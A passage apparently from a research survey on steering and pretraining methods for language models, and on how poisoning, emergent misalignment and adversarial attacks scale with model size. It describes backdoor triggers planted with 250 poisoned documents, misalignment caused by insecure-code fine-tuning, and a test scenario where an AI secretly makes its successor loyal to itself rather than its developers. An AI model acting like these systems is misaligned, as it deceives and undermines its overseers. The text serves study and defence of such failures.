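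The misaligned answers depended on both bad content and a prompt to continue it. When Liu and colleagues asked Gemini to continue in the style of bad documents, misaligned answers rose from 0% to 68.0%. The same request with safe documents had no such effect. In two tests, prompts that told the model to follow bad examples produced misaligned answers between 40% and 56% of the time. Adding a system message that called the examples untrusted evidence reduced this to none out of 105 answers in each test.

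The effect was smaller in Grok 4.1 and absent in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5. Several instruction-tuned open-weight Qwen and Mistral models also showed no consistent effect, even with 128 examples, and mostly refused or became incoherent. All the models were instruction-tuned, so the experiment doesn't show what a base model would do. A base model might be more susceptible because it has had less training to refuse and normally continues whatever pattern it is given.

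In Gemini, the effect of the financial advice was strongest with two to eight examples and weakened with more, because the model refused more often. This doesn't fit the simple mixture argument, in which every hostile example makes hostile output more likely. A long run of bad advice may be evidence of either a reckless assistant or an attack.

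## Are there firmer controls than prompting and fine-tuning?

A user can outweigh a prompt by adding more text, and a fine-tuned model may keep a trigger that brings unwanted behaviour back. Researchers have therefore tried two other methods. The first is to change a model's internal state while it writes, but so far this usually works less well than a good prompt. The second is to change pretraining, which looks more promising. One small model learned during pretraining to take instructions through a separate channel, and attackers who could only add text rarely overrode those instructions.

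### How a steering vector works

As a model reads and writes, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers. These numbers make up its internal state, and activation steering changes them. The simplest method starts with two sets of examples, such as 50 rude replies and 50 polite ones. The experimenter runs the model on all of them, records its state at one layer and subtracts one average from the other:

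v = average state for rude replies − average state for polite replies

Anything the two sets have in common, such as being in English, largely cancels out. The result is a steering vector, a direction that leads from polite to rude. As the model writes, a program adds a multiple of this vector to the state at that layer for every token:

new state = state + α × v

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α steers towards politeness. The refusal directions described earlier come from the same calculation, with harmful and harmless instructions as the two sets.

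A steering vector takes up no room in the prompt, and a user who can only enter text cannot remove it. However, applying one requires access to the model's internal state, which companies rarely give customers.

### Why prompts usually steer better

Wu and colleagues built AxBench to compare activation steering with prompting and fine-tuning. For each concept, they had 72 examples that expressed it and 72 that did not. A language model also wrote a prompt for each concept. They then steered two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models and combined the scores for concept, relevance and fluency into a harmonic mean from 0 to 2:

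| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning that learns edits to the internal state) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Low-rank adapter | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (a trained steering vector) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference between averages | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Prompting worked much better on the larger model than on the smaller one, while the simple vector worked no better. A larger model is better at understanding instructions, but this doesn't help with a fixed vector because it contains no instructions.

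The simple vectors were much better at detecting concepts than at producing them. Their average AUC for detecting whether text contained a concept was 0.94, slightly better than asking a language model (0.93). Directions taken from a trained classifier detected concepts equally well but had an average steering score of only 0.10. So a direction that detects a concept well may still work poorly for steering a model to produce it.

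Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, object that AxBench underestimated sparse autoencoders. When they used supervision to select and label the features, steering with those features scored close to the low-rank adapter. This is a fair correction, but the adapter itself scored below prompting on both models. The need for supervision also removes much of the appeal of sparse autoencoders, which is that they find features without labelled examples.

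The result also depends on how specific the goal is. Xu and colleagues tested this in March 2026 with SteerEval, a benchmark covering personality, sentiment and features of language. Each goal has three levels. For example, a model might have to be more repetitive, then do so by immediately paraphrasing itself, and finally include the exact characters "(i.e.,". These are the average scores for Gemma 2 9B, as harmonic means from 0 to 4:

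| Method | Broad trait | Manner | Exact wording | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 | 0.81 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 | 3.10 |
| RePS (a trained steering vector) | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 | 2.56 |
| Difference between averages | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 | 1.98 |

The averages for each level come from the study's detailed scores. In their text, Xu and colleagues instead report that the simple vector's score fell from 2.76 to 0.07. Those figures show the collapse just as clearly, but the detailed scores are more consistent with their remark that steering can match prompting on broad traits.

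The collapse probably happens because a program adds the same vector at every token. This suits a quality that runs through a whole text, such as enthusiasm. But an exact phrase has to appear once, in a suitable place, and a vector strong enough to produce it may also produce it where it doesn't belong. A prompt can state the phrase and let the model place it where it fits. Training the vector helps, but RePS averaged only about 1.0 for exact wording on the Qwen and Llama models in the same study.

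For hostile text, this means activation steering may be good at changing a model's general tone but bad at enforcing a rule about particular words. Xu and colleagues tested only single replies and one goal at a time, and did not test safety.

### Too little, then too much

Steering strength is difficult to set. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.42 million steered answers from three small instruction-tuned models, using 150 concepts, 50 prompts and many strengths. A judge model classified each answer as lacking the concept, successfully steered, or no longer a coherent answer to the prompt.

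The success rate rose and then fell as the steering strength increased. For example, a model steered towards emojis first writes an ordinary answer, then one with a few emojis, and finally almost nothing but emojis. Weak steering hardly changes which tokens are likely. Very strong steering probably puts the model in a state unlike any it reached during training, which its later layers cannot process properly.

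Averaged over all strengths, only 11% to 23% of steering attempts succeeded. This average understates how well steering would work in practice, because nobody would choose most of those strengths. But the best strength varied widely between concepts and somewhat between prompts, so a developer cannot reuse one setting everywhere. Fan and colleagues partly solved this by training a classifier to predict the outcome from the model's state during the first six tokens. Its F1 score on new concepts was about 0.72, where 1 is perfect, so a developer could use it to abandon many bad settings early.

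In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 models as the models summarized conversations, news stories and scientific papers. Steering worked well for sentiment, topic and reading difficulty, but it increased toxicity only at strengths that badly damaged the text, and some models ended up repeating toxic words in a loop. Braun and colleagues think safety training is the likely reason, but they did not compare the models with base versions, so the experiment cannot confirm this.

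Combining steering with a prompt could produce toxic summaries without the text breaking down completely. A model that resists each method alone may therefore not resist the two combined. The combination also gave the strongest control over the harmless properties.

Braun and colleagues found that steering alone gave stronger control than prompting in the smallest models, which seems to contradict AxBench. However, they scored control separately from quality, whereas AxBench combines the two, so in their tests a steering vector could score highly for sentiment even if it damaged the summary.

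The newest method brings activation steering level with prompting, but does so by imitating it. *DIAL* (2026) runs a model with and without an instruction and combines the two probabilities for each possible next token:

new probability is proportional to P(without instruction)^(1−α) × P(with instruction)^α

Setting α to 1 gives ordinary prompting. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and an instruction raises the first one's probability from 0.1 to 0.4. With α at 2, the formula gives the first token 0.4² ÷ 0.1 = 1.6 and the other 0.6² ÷ 0.9 = 0.4. Rescaling these values to sum to 1 gives the first token a probability of 0.8, so the formula has exaggerated the instruction's effect.

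Running the model twice for every token takes a lot of compute, so a small adapter learns to produce the same result by editing the model's internal state. On AxBench's concepts, Gemma 2 9B scored 1.059 with the adapter, 1.049 with a prompt and 1.198 with both. On 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a required format, the model followed every instruction in 53.8% of cases with the adapter alone, 72.8% with a prompt and about 77% with both. Activation steering is therefore most useful as an addition to a prompt.

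### Good and bad labels

All these methods try to control a model that has already learned to continue any kind of text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tried to build in control from the start, using a method called conditional pretraining. They used a toxicity classifier to score every sentence in the pretraining data, then put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each one. The model still learned from the toxic sentences, but it learned to expect them after the bad marker. To get clean text, the researchers prompted it with the good marker.

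The models were tiny, with 124 million weights, and were trained on 3.3 billion tokens. When they generated text without any other prompt, the average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional pretraining, about 13 times lower. The labels did not noticeably reduce the model's ability to predict text or learn new tasks. However, the same classifier labelled the training data and scored the results, so the model may partly have learned to avoid whatever that classifier scores as toxic.

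Labels had worked much less well in *RealToxicityPrompts*, where a "non-toxic" label hardly reduced GPT-2's toxicity. The two tests are not directly comparable, because GPT-2 was given a toxic half-sentence to continue. But Korbak and colleagues also found that labelling each sentence worked substantially better than labelling whole documents. A document can be polite in one paragraph and abusive in the next, so a single label is a poor guide to any particular sentence.

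Korbak and colleagues then tested adding the labels later, after ordinary pretraining on the first 50% or 90% of the data. Neither version matched the model that had labels throughout. In a related test on leaking personal information, the leakage score was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels for the second half and 0.0023 with labels only at the end.

They also had InstructGPT search for prompts that produced offensive replies, building on the most successful ones for ten rounds. After the last round, the labelled model was still up to ten times less toxic than the ordinary one, but its toxicity kept rising with no sign of levelling off. The mixture argument implies this pattern for behaviour that training has made rare but not removed. The labels were also part of the text, so the control was not separate from what a user writes.

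### Stories about well-behaved AIs

Pretraining can also change what a model expects of an AI assistant. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model that has read many stories about dangerous AIs is more likely to behave like one. They compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each pretrained on about 500 billion tokens and midtrained on 50 billion. One was trained on ordinary data, and another on data with most discussion of AI filtered out, which affected about 9% of the documents. The other two were trained on ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AIs in difficult situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

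The test had 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad course of action. In one, an AI designing its successor has to choose between making it loyal to the developers' goals and secretly making it loyal to its own. For 2,671 of the questions, based on articles, Tice and colleagues had also generated documents about similar situations. They generated none for the other 1,503, which were based on textbooks. The table gives the share of bad choices by the base models:

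| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would give 50%, so the ordinary model had almost no preference, rather than a malicious one. The model with positive examples clearly preferred the good choice, even on questions without matching documents. Adding good examples also worked much better than removing discussion of AI. This fits the many-writers view, because a model trained on little text about AIs in difficult situations has little evidence about what a good AI would do.

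The negative documents had a small effect, and only on the questions they matched. This is weaker evidence that frightening stories make AIs dangerous, although filtering out ordinary discussion of AI did reduce bad choices.

All four models then had the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the ordinary model still made bad choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with positive examples. This training narrowed the gap from 36 percentage points to 25. Surprisingly, the model that had read about badly behaved AIs now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad behaviour in pretraining may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

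Developers may not need to repeat pretraining to get most of the benefit. After later training, models made bad choices 13.2% of the time if they were trained on the positive documents throughout, and 15.2% if they were trained on them only in an extra stage at the end, which made up about 1% of the training. This differs from Korbak and colleagues' finding that labels work best when used from the start. The two studies tested different things, and a tendency to write toxic text may need more correction than what a model has learned about how AI assistants behave. Average accuracy on seven ability tests fell modestly, from 49% to between 45% and 47%.

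Alignment pretraining did not protect models against emergent misalignment. The positive examples changed which character the model played by default, but narrow harmful fine-tuning could still make it behave badly outside the fine-tuned domain. A plausible explanation, based on the persona account, is that training on examples of good AIs does not remove the bad characters the model has also learned.

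The test is also narrow. A model picks one of two written answers, which shows what it expects an assistant to choose but not what it would do in a long task. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, because each run took about 20,000 processor-hours. They also did not use the heavy reinforcement learning that companies now use, and that training could weaken the effect.

### A control channel outside the text

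Castillo and colleagues combined conditional pretraining with a different architecture. They trained Mancelle-3B, released in November 2026, to take its controls through a channel separate from the text. A prompt can still influence what the model writes, but it cannot directly change the controls.

The model's encoder takes a list of features that the next stretch of text should or should not have, and its decoder takes the text so far and generates the next token. The decoder can use the encoder's output at every step, but the encoder receives nothing from the decoder. In an ordinary chat model, by contrast, the developer's instructions and the user's text share one channel.

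To teach the decoder to use this channel, Castillo and colleagues cut documents into stretches of about 256 tokens. They ran each stretch through another model and used a sparse autoencoder to identify its features. After removing poor features and grouping similar ones, they had 844 possible controls, whereas Korbak and colleagues had only good and bad labels. During pretraining, the encoder received some of the features of the upcoming text. These helped the decoder predict that text, so training encouraged it to use them. Castillo and colleagues also spliced documents together so that the earlier text was less useful for predicting what came next.

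In ordinary use, the features of text that Mancelle-3B hasn't written yet are unknown, so the model predicts them, and steering blends the desired features into that prediction. A user's text can influence the predicted features, which may be a weakness. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge this but expect that exploiting it would require access to the model's internals.

Without an attacker, Mancelle-3B could be steered about as strongly as Qwen2.5 3B and SmolLM3 3B could with prompting, though its answers were worse overall. Those two models had more than 20 times as much pretraining, so a fairer comparison is Pythia 2.8B, an older base model that Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned on similar conversations. Mancelle-3B could be steered more strongly than Pythia could with ordinary prompting, low-rank adapters or activation steering. But after extra training on following steering instructions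 in its prompt, Pythia could be steered more strongly than Mancelle-3B.

The advantage appeared when someone tried to undo the steering. In one test, a language model proposed up to eight additions to the user's request, meant to remove the desired concept from the reply. Qwen and SmolLM3, steered by prompts, kept only 26% and 19% of their concept scores. In another test, reinforcement learning trained an attacker to write such additions. These are the results for Mancelle-3B and the specially trained versions of Pythia:

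| How the model receives the concept | Score kept in first test | Concepts removed by trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, instruction in prompt | 85% | 21 of 47 |
| Pythia, list of features in prompt | 73% | 11 of 33 |
| Mancelle-3B, features taken from examples | 92% | 2 of 37 |
| Mancelle-3B, features taken from a description | 88% | 1 of 33 |

In the first test, extra training gave Pythia most of the same protection without a separate channel. The difference was much larger against the trained attacker, which removed 45% of concepts from Pythia with an instruction in the prompt but 5% or less from Mancelle-3B. A third attack directly optimized the numbers that represent four extra tokens, which a user could not do by typing. Under this attack, Mancelle-3B kept 81% of its concept score, while the specially trained versions of Pythia kept 33% to 42%.

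Differences in data could explain some of this, so Castillo and colleagues also trained two much smaller models with the same data and training method, one with a control channel (412 million weights) and one ordinary model (399 million). After the attacks, the model with the channel scored between 1.25 and 1.50 out of 2 for the concept, while the best method on the ordinary model scored at most 0.83. This is the best evidence that the channel itself causes the difference.

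These results don't show that the channel would keep a model safe. The attackers were trying to remove AxBench concepts from the model's replies, and most of those concepts have nothing to do with harm. A safety control usually has to keep something out of replies under every prompt, which is a different task from keeping a harmless subject in. Attackers who could write directly into the model's internal state weakened the channel about as much as they weakened other kinds of steering. Anyone who downloads the model can do this, or can put different features into the channel.

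Mancelle-3B is also a weak model. It scored 35% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 39% for Pythia and 57% for Qwen. It solved 14% of a set of coding problems, while Qwen solved 69%. Castillo and colleagues attribute the small gap with Pythia to repeating the same data almost ten times. Labelling enough fresh data to avoid the repetition would have taken about half as much computing power as the pretraining itself. It is not yet known whether a model can have this kind of channel and still compete with the best ordinary models.

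### Should developers remove bad data?

Labels and control channels let a model learn from harmful text without writing it by default. A developer could instead remove such text before pretraining. The earlier experiments by Welbl and colleagues showed that this can sharply reduce toxicity but make a model's predictions worse, especially for text about minorities. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that filtering out toxic text makes a model less likely to write it but also worse at recognizing it. Filtering for general quality also made the model worse at recognizing toxic text, and the model wrote more of it.

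Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that training on some toxic data can make a finished model less toxic. They trained versions of Olmo 1B on a fixed amount of clean web text plus 4chan posts, which made up 0% to 25% of the total. Base models trained on more of these posts produced more toxic text. But when Li and colleagues told the models to be respectful or used activation steering against toxicity, the models trained on some toxic data became less toxic than those trained on none.

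Their explanation concerns how a model stores concepts. It has more concepts to represent than numbers in its internal state, so some have to share directions. A concept that rarely appears in training may get a direction that overlaps heavily with others. Li and colleagues measure the overlap between two directions of length 1 as

overlap = |v₁ · v₂|

The overlap between two directions is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Suppose the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for mentions of gay people. Moving the model's state one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units away from mentions of gay people, so the model may stop mentioning them. With an overlap of 0.2, this unintended shift is a quarter as large.

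In a toy model with 12 concepts and only four numbers to represent them, giving an underrepresented concept more training data reduced its overlap with the others. The evidence from Olmo is less direct. Classifiers reading the internal state detected toxicity only about one percentage point more accurately, on average, in the model with 25% toxic data. But that model also had more attention heads that were especially good at detecting toxicity, which matters because Li and colleagues steered only the 30 best heads.

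With strong steering, toxicity fell as the share of toxic training data grew, but then began to rise again, and the paper does not recommend using as much as 25%. The models were also small, and a large model trained on ordinary web pages may already have enough examples of toxicity in its data. Adding toxic data helps only if someone steers the model afterwards. If a developer releases the base model without steering, the added data makes it worse.

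Removing data may make more sense when the aim is to withhold a skill. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro and planned to make its weights public. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from both the pretraining data and the reinforcement learning tasks, while trying to keep the model's general programming ability. On the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures.

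Removing the data doubled the model's failure rate on hacking tasks, but the model could still do most of them, and Moonshot says it outperformed the previous version. The effect was probably limited because finding flaws in software depends heavily on understanding code, an ability Moonshot wanted to keep. Filtering may work better for isolated facts. Tice and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which rigorous filtering left models knowing very little about particular technical subjects.

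The best choice therefore depends on what the developer wants to prevent. Removing all hostile text from the training data gives up useful knowledge for little protection, because a model has to recognize insults to avoid them, and one trained without them could still learn to insult people from a few examples in a prompt. Removing detailed instructions for causing serious harm makes more sense, because a model can recognize a dangerous request without having learned how to carry it out. This is especially worthwhile when the weights will be public, since users can then switch off any steering or control channel but would have to supply the missing knowledge themselves.

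## Do results from small models hold for larger ones?

Many of the experiments above used models with fewer than 15 billion weights, because large models are expensive to train. The results don't all carry over to larger models in the same way. Larger models usually learn more from fine-tuning, including unwanted behavior, so a small model can look safe after fine-tuning that would make a larger one unsafe. A model's resistance to attacks depends heavily on its safety training and is hard to predict from size alone.

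### Fine-tuning usually affects larger models more

Emergent misalignment is the clearest example. Betley and colleagues trained models on insecure code and found misalignment rates of about 20% in GPT-4o and 50% in GPT-4.1. Among weaker models, GPT-3.5 showed very little misalignment, GPT-4o mini showed almost none, and GPT-4.1 mini showed less than GPT-4.1.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of size. OpenAI doesn't publish the models' sizes, and GPT-4.1 is newer than GPT-4o. The comparisons therefore show a trend of growing ability, which could come from size, better data or different later training.

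Tests on open models are easier to interpret. Turner and colleagues, cited by Betley and colleagues, tested chat models from three families, with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. Larger models gave misaligned answers more often in the Qwen and Llama families, but not in Gemma. Betley and colleagues think weak models may lack the fairly advanced reasoning needed to infer a malicious intention from training data. But even some models with 0.5 billion weights became misaligned, so the effect can't always require advanced reasoning.

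*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* extends the comparison to models with up to 671 billion weights. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and separately on secure code, then measured how much worse the insecure-code version scored on a 10-point alignment scale. The difference was significant in both training runs only for Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek V3.1, the two largest models they tuned. With GPT-4o included, the correlation between model size and the strength of the effect was 0.67.

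When reckless medical advice replaced insecure code, all 12 models became misaligned, including the small ones that had seemed immune, and the correlation with size rose to 0.90.

The correlations are based on few models, and the largest ones may account for much of them. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite a study of models with 1 to 32 billion weights in which the larger models were less misaligned, though that trend could be due to chance. They suggest that insecure code may have a consistent effect only above a certain model size.

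Another possibility is that larger models become misaligned earlier in training. In runs of about 40 steps, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment came at step 8 in DeepSeek V3.1, at step 12 or 24 in Qwen3 235B, and at step 28 in the one affected run of Llama 3.1 70B. Smaller models might catch up with more training, although misalignment levelled off in a 32-billion-weight Qwen model that Betley and colleagues trained for longer.

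Pairs of models with the same size help to separate size from later training. These are the average effects of insecure code over two runs:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1, 671 billion weights | 1.82 | 3.74 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 1.53 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 0.67 | 0.27 |

Instruction tuning was associated with a stronger effect in DeepSeek and a weaker one in the other two families. The Llama models are slightly different versions, 3.1 and 3.3, and each base model's effect was significant in only one run. Still, because models of equal size differed this much, comparing a small tuned model with a large base model would provide little evidence about the effect of size.

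Larger models also seem to learn faster from fine-tuning data that someone has poisoned by mixing in harmful examples. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) found this on average across several model families, but Gemma 2 appeared to show the reverse. Gemma is an exception in two separate lines of research, and the reasons are unclear. Fine-tuning on beneficial examples can also have more effect on larger models, as it did with the 80 texts that Solaiman and Dennison wrote for GPT-3.

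### Some effects barely change with size

Meinke and Evans (2023), in *Tell, Don't Show*, expected larger models to rely more on general statements in their training data, since applying a statement to a new case takes some reasoning. They fine-tuned models on short profiles of teachers. In some runs, about 80% of the European teachers were men and 80% of the African teachers were women, and in others the pattern was reversed. The training data also included statements about countries missing from the profiles, for example that nearly all of a country's teachers were women.

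They then measured how far the statements moved the model's predictions in the stated direction:

effect = ln(odds with the statements) − ln(odds without them)

The last column of this table shows the probability of the stated gender with each effect, assuming it would be 20% without the effect.

| Model | Effect | Probability after the statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 0.4 billion weights | 0.31 | 25% |
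| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 0.18 | 23% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 0.36 | 26% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 0.52 | 30% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 1.46 | 52% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 0.99 | 40% |

A model whose outputs fully reflected the statements would give a probability of about 90%. Making GPT-3 more than 400 times larger brought it only slightly closer to this. When the training data also contained accurate statements about countries in the profiles, the effects in GPT-3 varied even less with size, ranging from 0.50 to 0.64. The effect in Llama 2 7B was about four times as large as in the GPT-3 model of nearly the same size, so the model family or the way it was fine-tuned mattered more than size. All these models are old, and newer ones may make better use of such statements.

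*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents in the pretraining data were enough to make models with 0.6 to 13 billion weights produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

The models were about equally vulnerable to the same 250 documents, although these made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's, a share about 22 times smaller. The number of documents is more relevant to security than their share of the data, because an attacker has to write the documents, and that job gets no easier or harder when a developer adds clean data.

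Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the behaviour survives realistic safety training.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, did test how a different behaviour changes after instruction tuning. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on data that favoured one company over a competitor. With the same share of poisoned data, the effect on base models was roughly the same across sizes. But after the same instruction tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

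The direction of this trend may depend on what the model learned. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models were more likely to keep a hidden trigger through later training, although the earlier researchers had not planted it during pretraining. A trigger phrase almost never appears in ordinary data, so little of the later training works against it, whereas a preference between two companies affects ordinary answers, which later training can change. Sensitivity to poisoning can also change during training, as *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found.

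### Size is not a defence by itself

In its July 2024 report *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI tested whether larger models are harder to attack. Pythia models with 7 million to 1 billion weights did simple tasks such as recognizing spam, while automated attacks added text to make them answer wrongly. Larger models resisted somewhat better on average, but the trend was noisy. Using a slightly earlier version of the same model could affect resistance more than doubling the model's size, and sometimes more than making it ten times larger.

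The trend became much clearer after adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked examples paired with the correct answers. Larger models improved faster and ended up more robust.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the work, tested Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights and added Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion. Without adversarial training, the benefit of size depended on the task. When Pythia classified film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million.

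When the task was to refuse harmful requests, Qwen's chat models became steadily harder to attack as their size increased. Howe and colleagues attribute this to the models' safety training. That fits the red-teaming results of Ganguli and colleagues, in which only the models trained with RLHF seemed to become harder to attack with size.

The later version also qualifies the benefits of adversarial training. Larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation. Those that started with an advantage kept it but did not increase it.

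Later experiments contradicted one of the 2024 findings. The first report found that training against a weak attack also protected models against a stronger one, but only if the models were large enough. In the later experiments, small models benefited more than large ones. Larger models did adapt better when the attacking text moved to a slightly different place in the prompt, though models of every size did badly when it moved to the beginning.

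At any given model size, doubling both sides' computation helped attackers more than defenders. This advantage shrank as models grew, so Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually win. This is a long extrapolation from classifiers with at most 12 billion weights.

The amount of computation an attack requires can also be a misleading measure of safety. An attacker has to run the model many times, and each run of a larger model takes more computation, so the total rises even if the model is no better at resisting attacks. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared three sizes of Qwen2.5 and found that larger models took more computation to attack but were not necessarily more robust to an equivalent degree.

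### The case for small "analog" models

*Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, October 2025) proposes a law based on the idea that safety research on small models carries over to larger ones. A company that released a frontier model would also have to publish an analog with 0.5% to 5% as many weights. The analog would be trained on the same data with the same objectives, and trained further to imitate the full model (distillation). Outside researchers could use the analog to look for safety interventions, which the company could apply to the original. Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion weights would cost about $93,000.

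They expect interventions to transfer because models' internal representations become more alike as models grow, and because abilities improve smoothly with size. Their most direct evidence comes from two studies of steering vectors:

| Vector made on | Applied to | Increase in size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion weights | Qwen, 1.5 billion | 3 times | A hidden trigger worked under 5% of the time, down from about 100% |
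| Qwen, 0.5 billion | Llama 3, 3 billion | 6 times | The same |
| Llama 3, 1 or 3 billion | Llama 3, 8 billion | 8 or 2.7 times | Same response as to a vector made on the larger model |
| GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL | About 2 times | Toxicity fell by 20–25%, as in the smaller model |

If an analog has 0.5% to 5% of the original's weights, interventions would need to transfer to a model 20 to 200 times larger. The largest increase tested here is eightfold. Upadhyay and colleagues also cite similar token representations in models with 1 to 70 billion weights, which makes transfer across a larger increase plausible but doesn't test whether interventions transfer.

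Even a vector that transfers successfully may give only weak control. A 20–25% reduction in toxicity leaves most of it in place, and a good prompt might reduce it more. Moving a vector between models also requires a mathematical translation between their internal representations, so only a closed model's developer could do it.

A more serious problem is that the analog may not have the fault that researchers need to fix. An analog of DeepSeek V3.1 would have between 3.4 and 34 billion weights. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, training on insecure code did not make any of the instruction-tuned models in that range significantly more misaligned, but it had the strongest effect on DeepSeek V3.1 itself. Distillation might make an analog behave more like the original than another small model would, but someone would have to test that.

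A fair test would set the conditions for failure in advance. Researchers could develop an intervention on an analog, transfer it to a model at least 20 times larger, and compare it with a simple prompt and with the same kind of intervention developed on the larger model. The approach would fail for that behaviour if the transferred intervention lost most of its effect or did much more damage to other abilities. It would also fail if the larger model had a harmful tendency that the analog lacked. The transfer experiments in the table cost less than $80 in computing time, so a more demanding version should be affordable.

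The evidence is good enough to make analogs attractive for research, but it does not justify treating a safe analog as evidence that the original is safe.

### When to extend a result upward

If fine-tuning on a dataset makes a small model hostile, a larger model will probably learn at least as much from it, though the exact rate may be quite different and Gemma may be an exception. A dataset's failure to affect a small model is only weak evidence that it won't affect a larger one, so tests on small models tend to underestimate the risk of harmful fine-tuning.

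Results from small models may also understate what a prompt can do, since AxBench found that prompts worked much better on its larger model. Results about attacks don't reliably overstate or understate what happens in larger models, and it is reasonable to extend them only between models with similar safety training.

Testing a series of model sizes is much more informative than testing one, because it can show whether an effect grows with size, stays flat or just varies from model to model. Someone who tested only the two smallest GPT-3 models would have concluded that general statements matter less as models grow. The best series uses models from one family, trained the same way, with several runs at each size, and then repeats the comparison in another family.

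As a rough limit, it seems reasonable to extend a steady trend by about the same factor as the range of model sizes tested. The largest model in the poisoning experiments had 13 billion weights, about 22 times as many as the smallest, so the result would extend to roughly 280 billion weights, and only for similarly simple behaviours.

The alignment pretraining experiment by Tice and colleagues used only one size of model. Good examples in pretraining will probably influence larger base models too. But Graf and colleagues found that later training removes more of what larger models learned in pretraining. If that applies here, the advantage that remained after later training is less likely to hold for larger models than the bigger advantage measured before it.

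## What do demonstrations on unaligned models show about deployed systems?

Deployed systems differ from the models in these experiments in more than size. A deployed system usually also has safety training, a system prompt, filters, and monitoring that lets the company notice and respond to abuse, and experiments on a base model don't test any of these.

| What researchers test | Safety training | System prompt | Filters | Monitoring |
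|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | No | No | No | No |
| Downloaded instruction-tuned model | Yes | No | No | No |
| Model behind a company's developer interface | Yes | Usually the researchers' own | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Finished product | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If a base model writes abuse after three examples, it learned to write abuse in pretraining, and a short prompt can elicit it. The experiment shows what behavior safety training has to suppress, and some effects of pretraining remain after that training. It can't show whether the chat version would refuse or whether a filter would catch the reply.

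The added layers don't always make a system safer, though. A badly written system prompt can make a model's output more hostile, and a product that reads other people's posts lets strangers influence what it writes.

### Possibility and frequency

A demonstration shows that an output is possible. How often users will see it also depends on how often they write something that leads to it:

overall rate = sum, over all kinds of conversation, of (share of conversations × failure rate in them)

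Suppose a special prompt makes a model hostile 90% of the time but appears in only one conversation in a million. It would cause 0.9 hostile replies per million conversations. If 1% of conversations are heated arguments, and the model turns hostile in 0.1% of those, heated arguments would cause ten hostile replies per million conversations. Only the special prompt would make an impressive demonstration, but heated arguments would cause about eleven times as many hostile replies. But an attacker can use the special prompt every time, so the 90% rate matters more for deliberate misuse.

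*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI estimates the overall rate. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. After the release, the researchers graded real conversations the same way and compared the rates. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

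When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For disallowed content alone, it was right 92% of the time, while a standard test made of prompts chosen because they had caused failures before was right 54% of the time, little better than chance.

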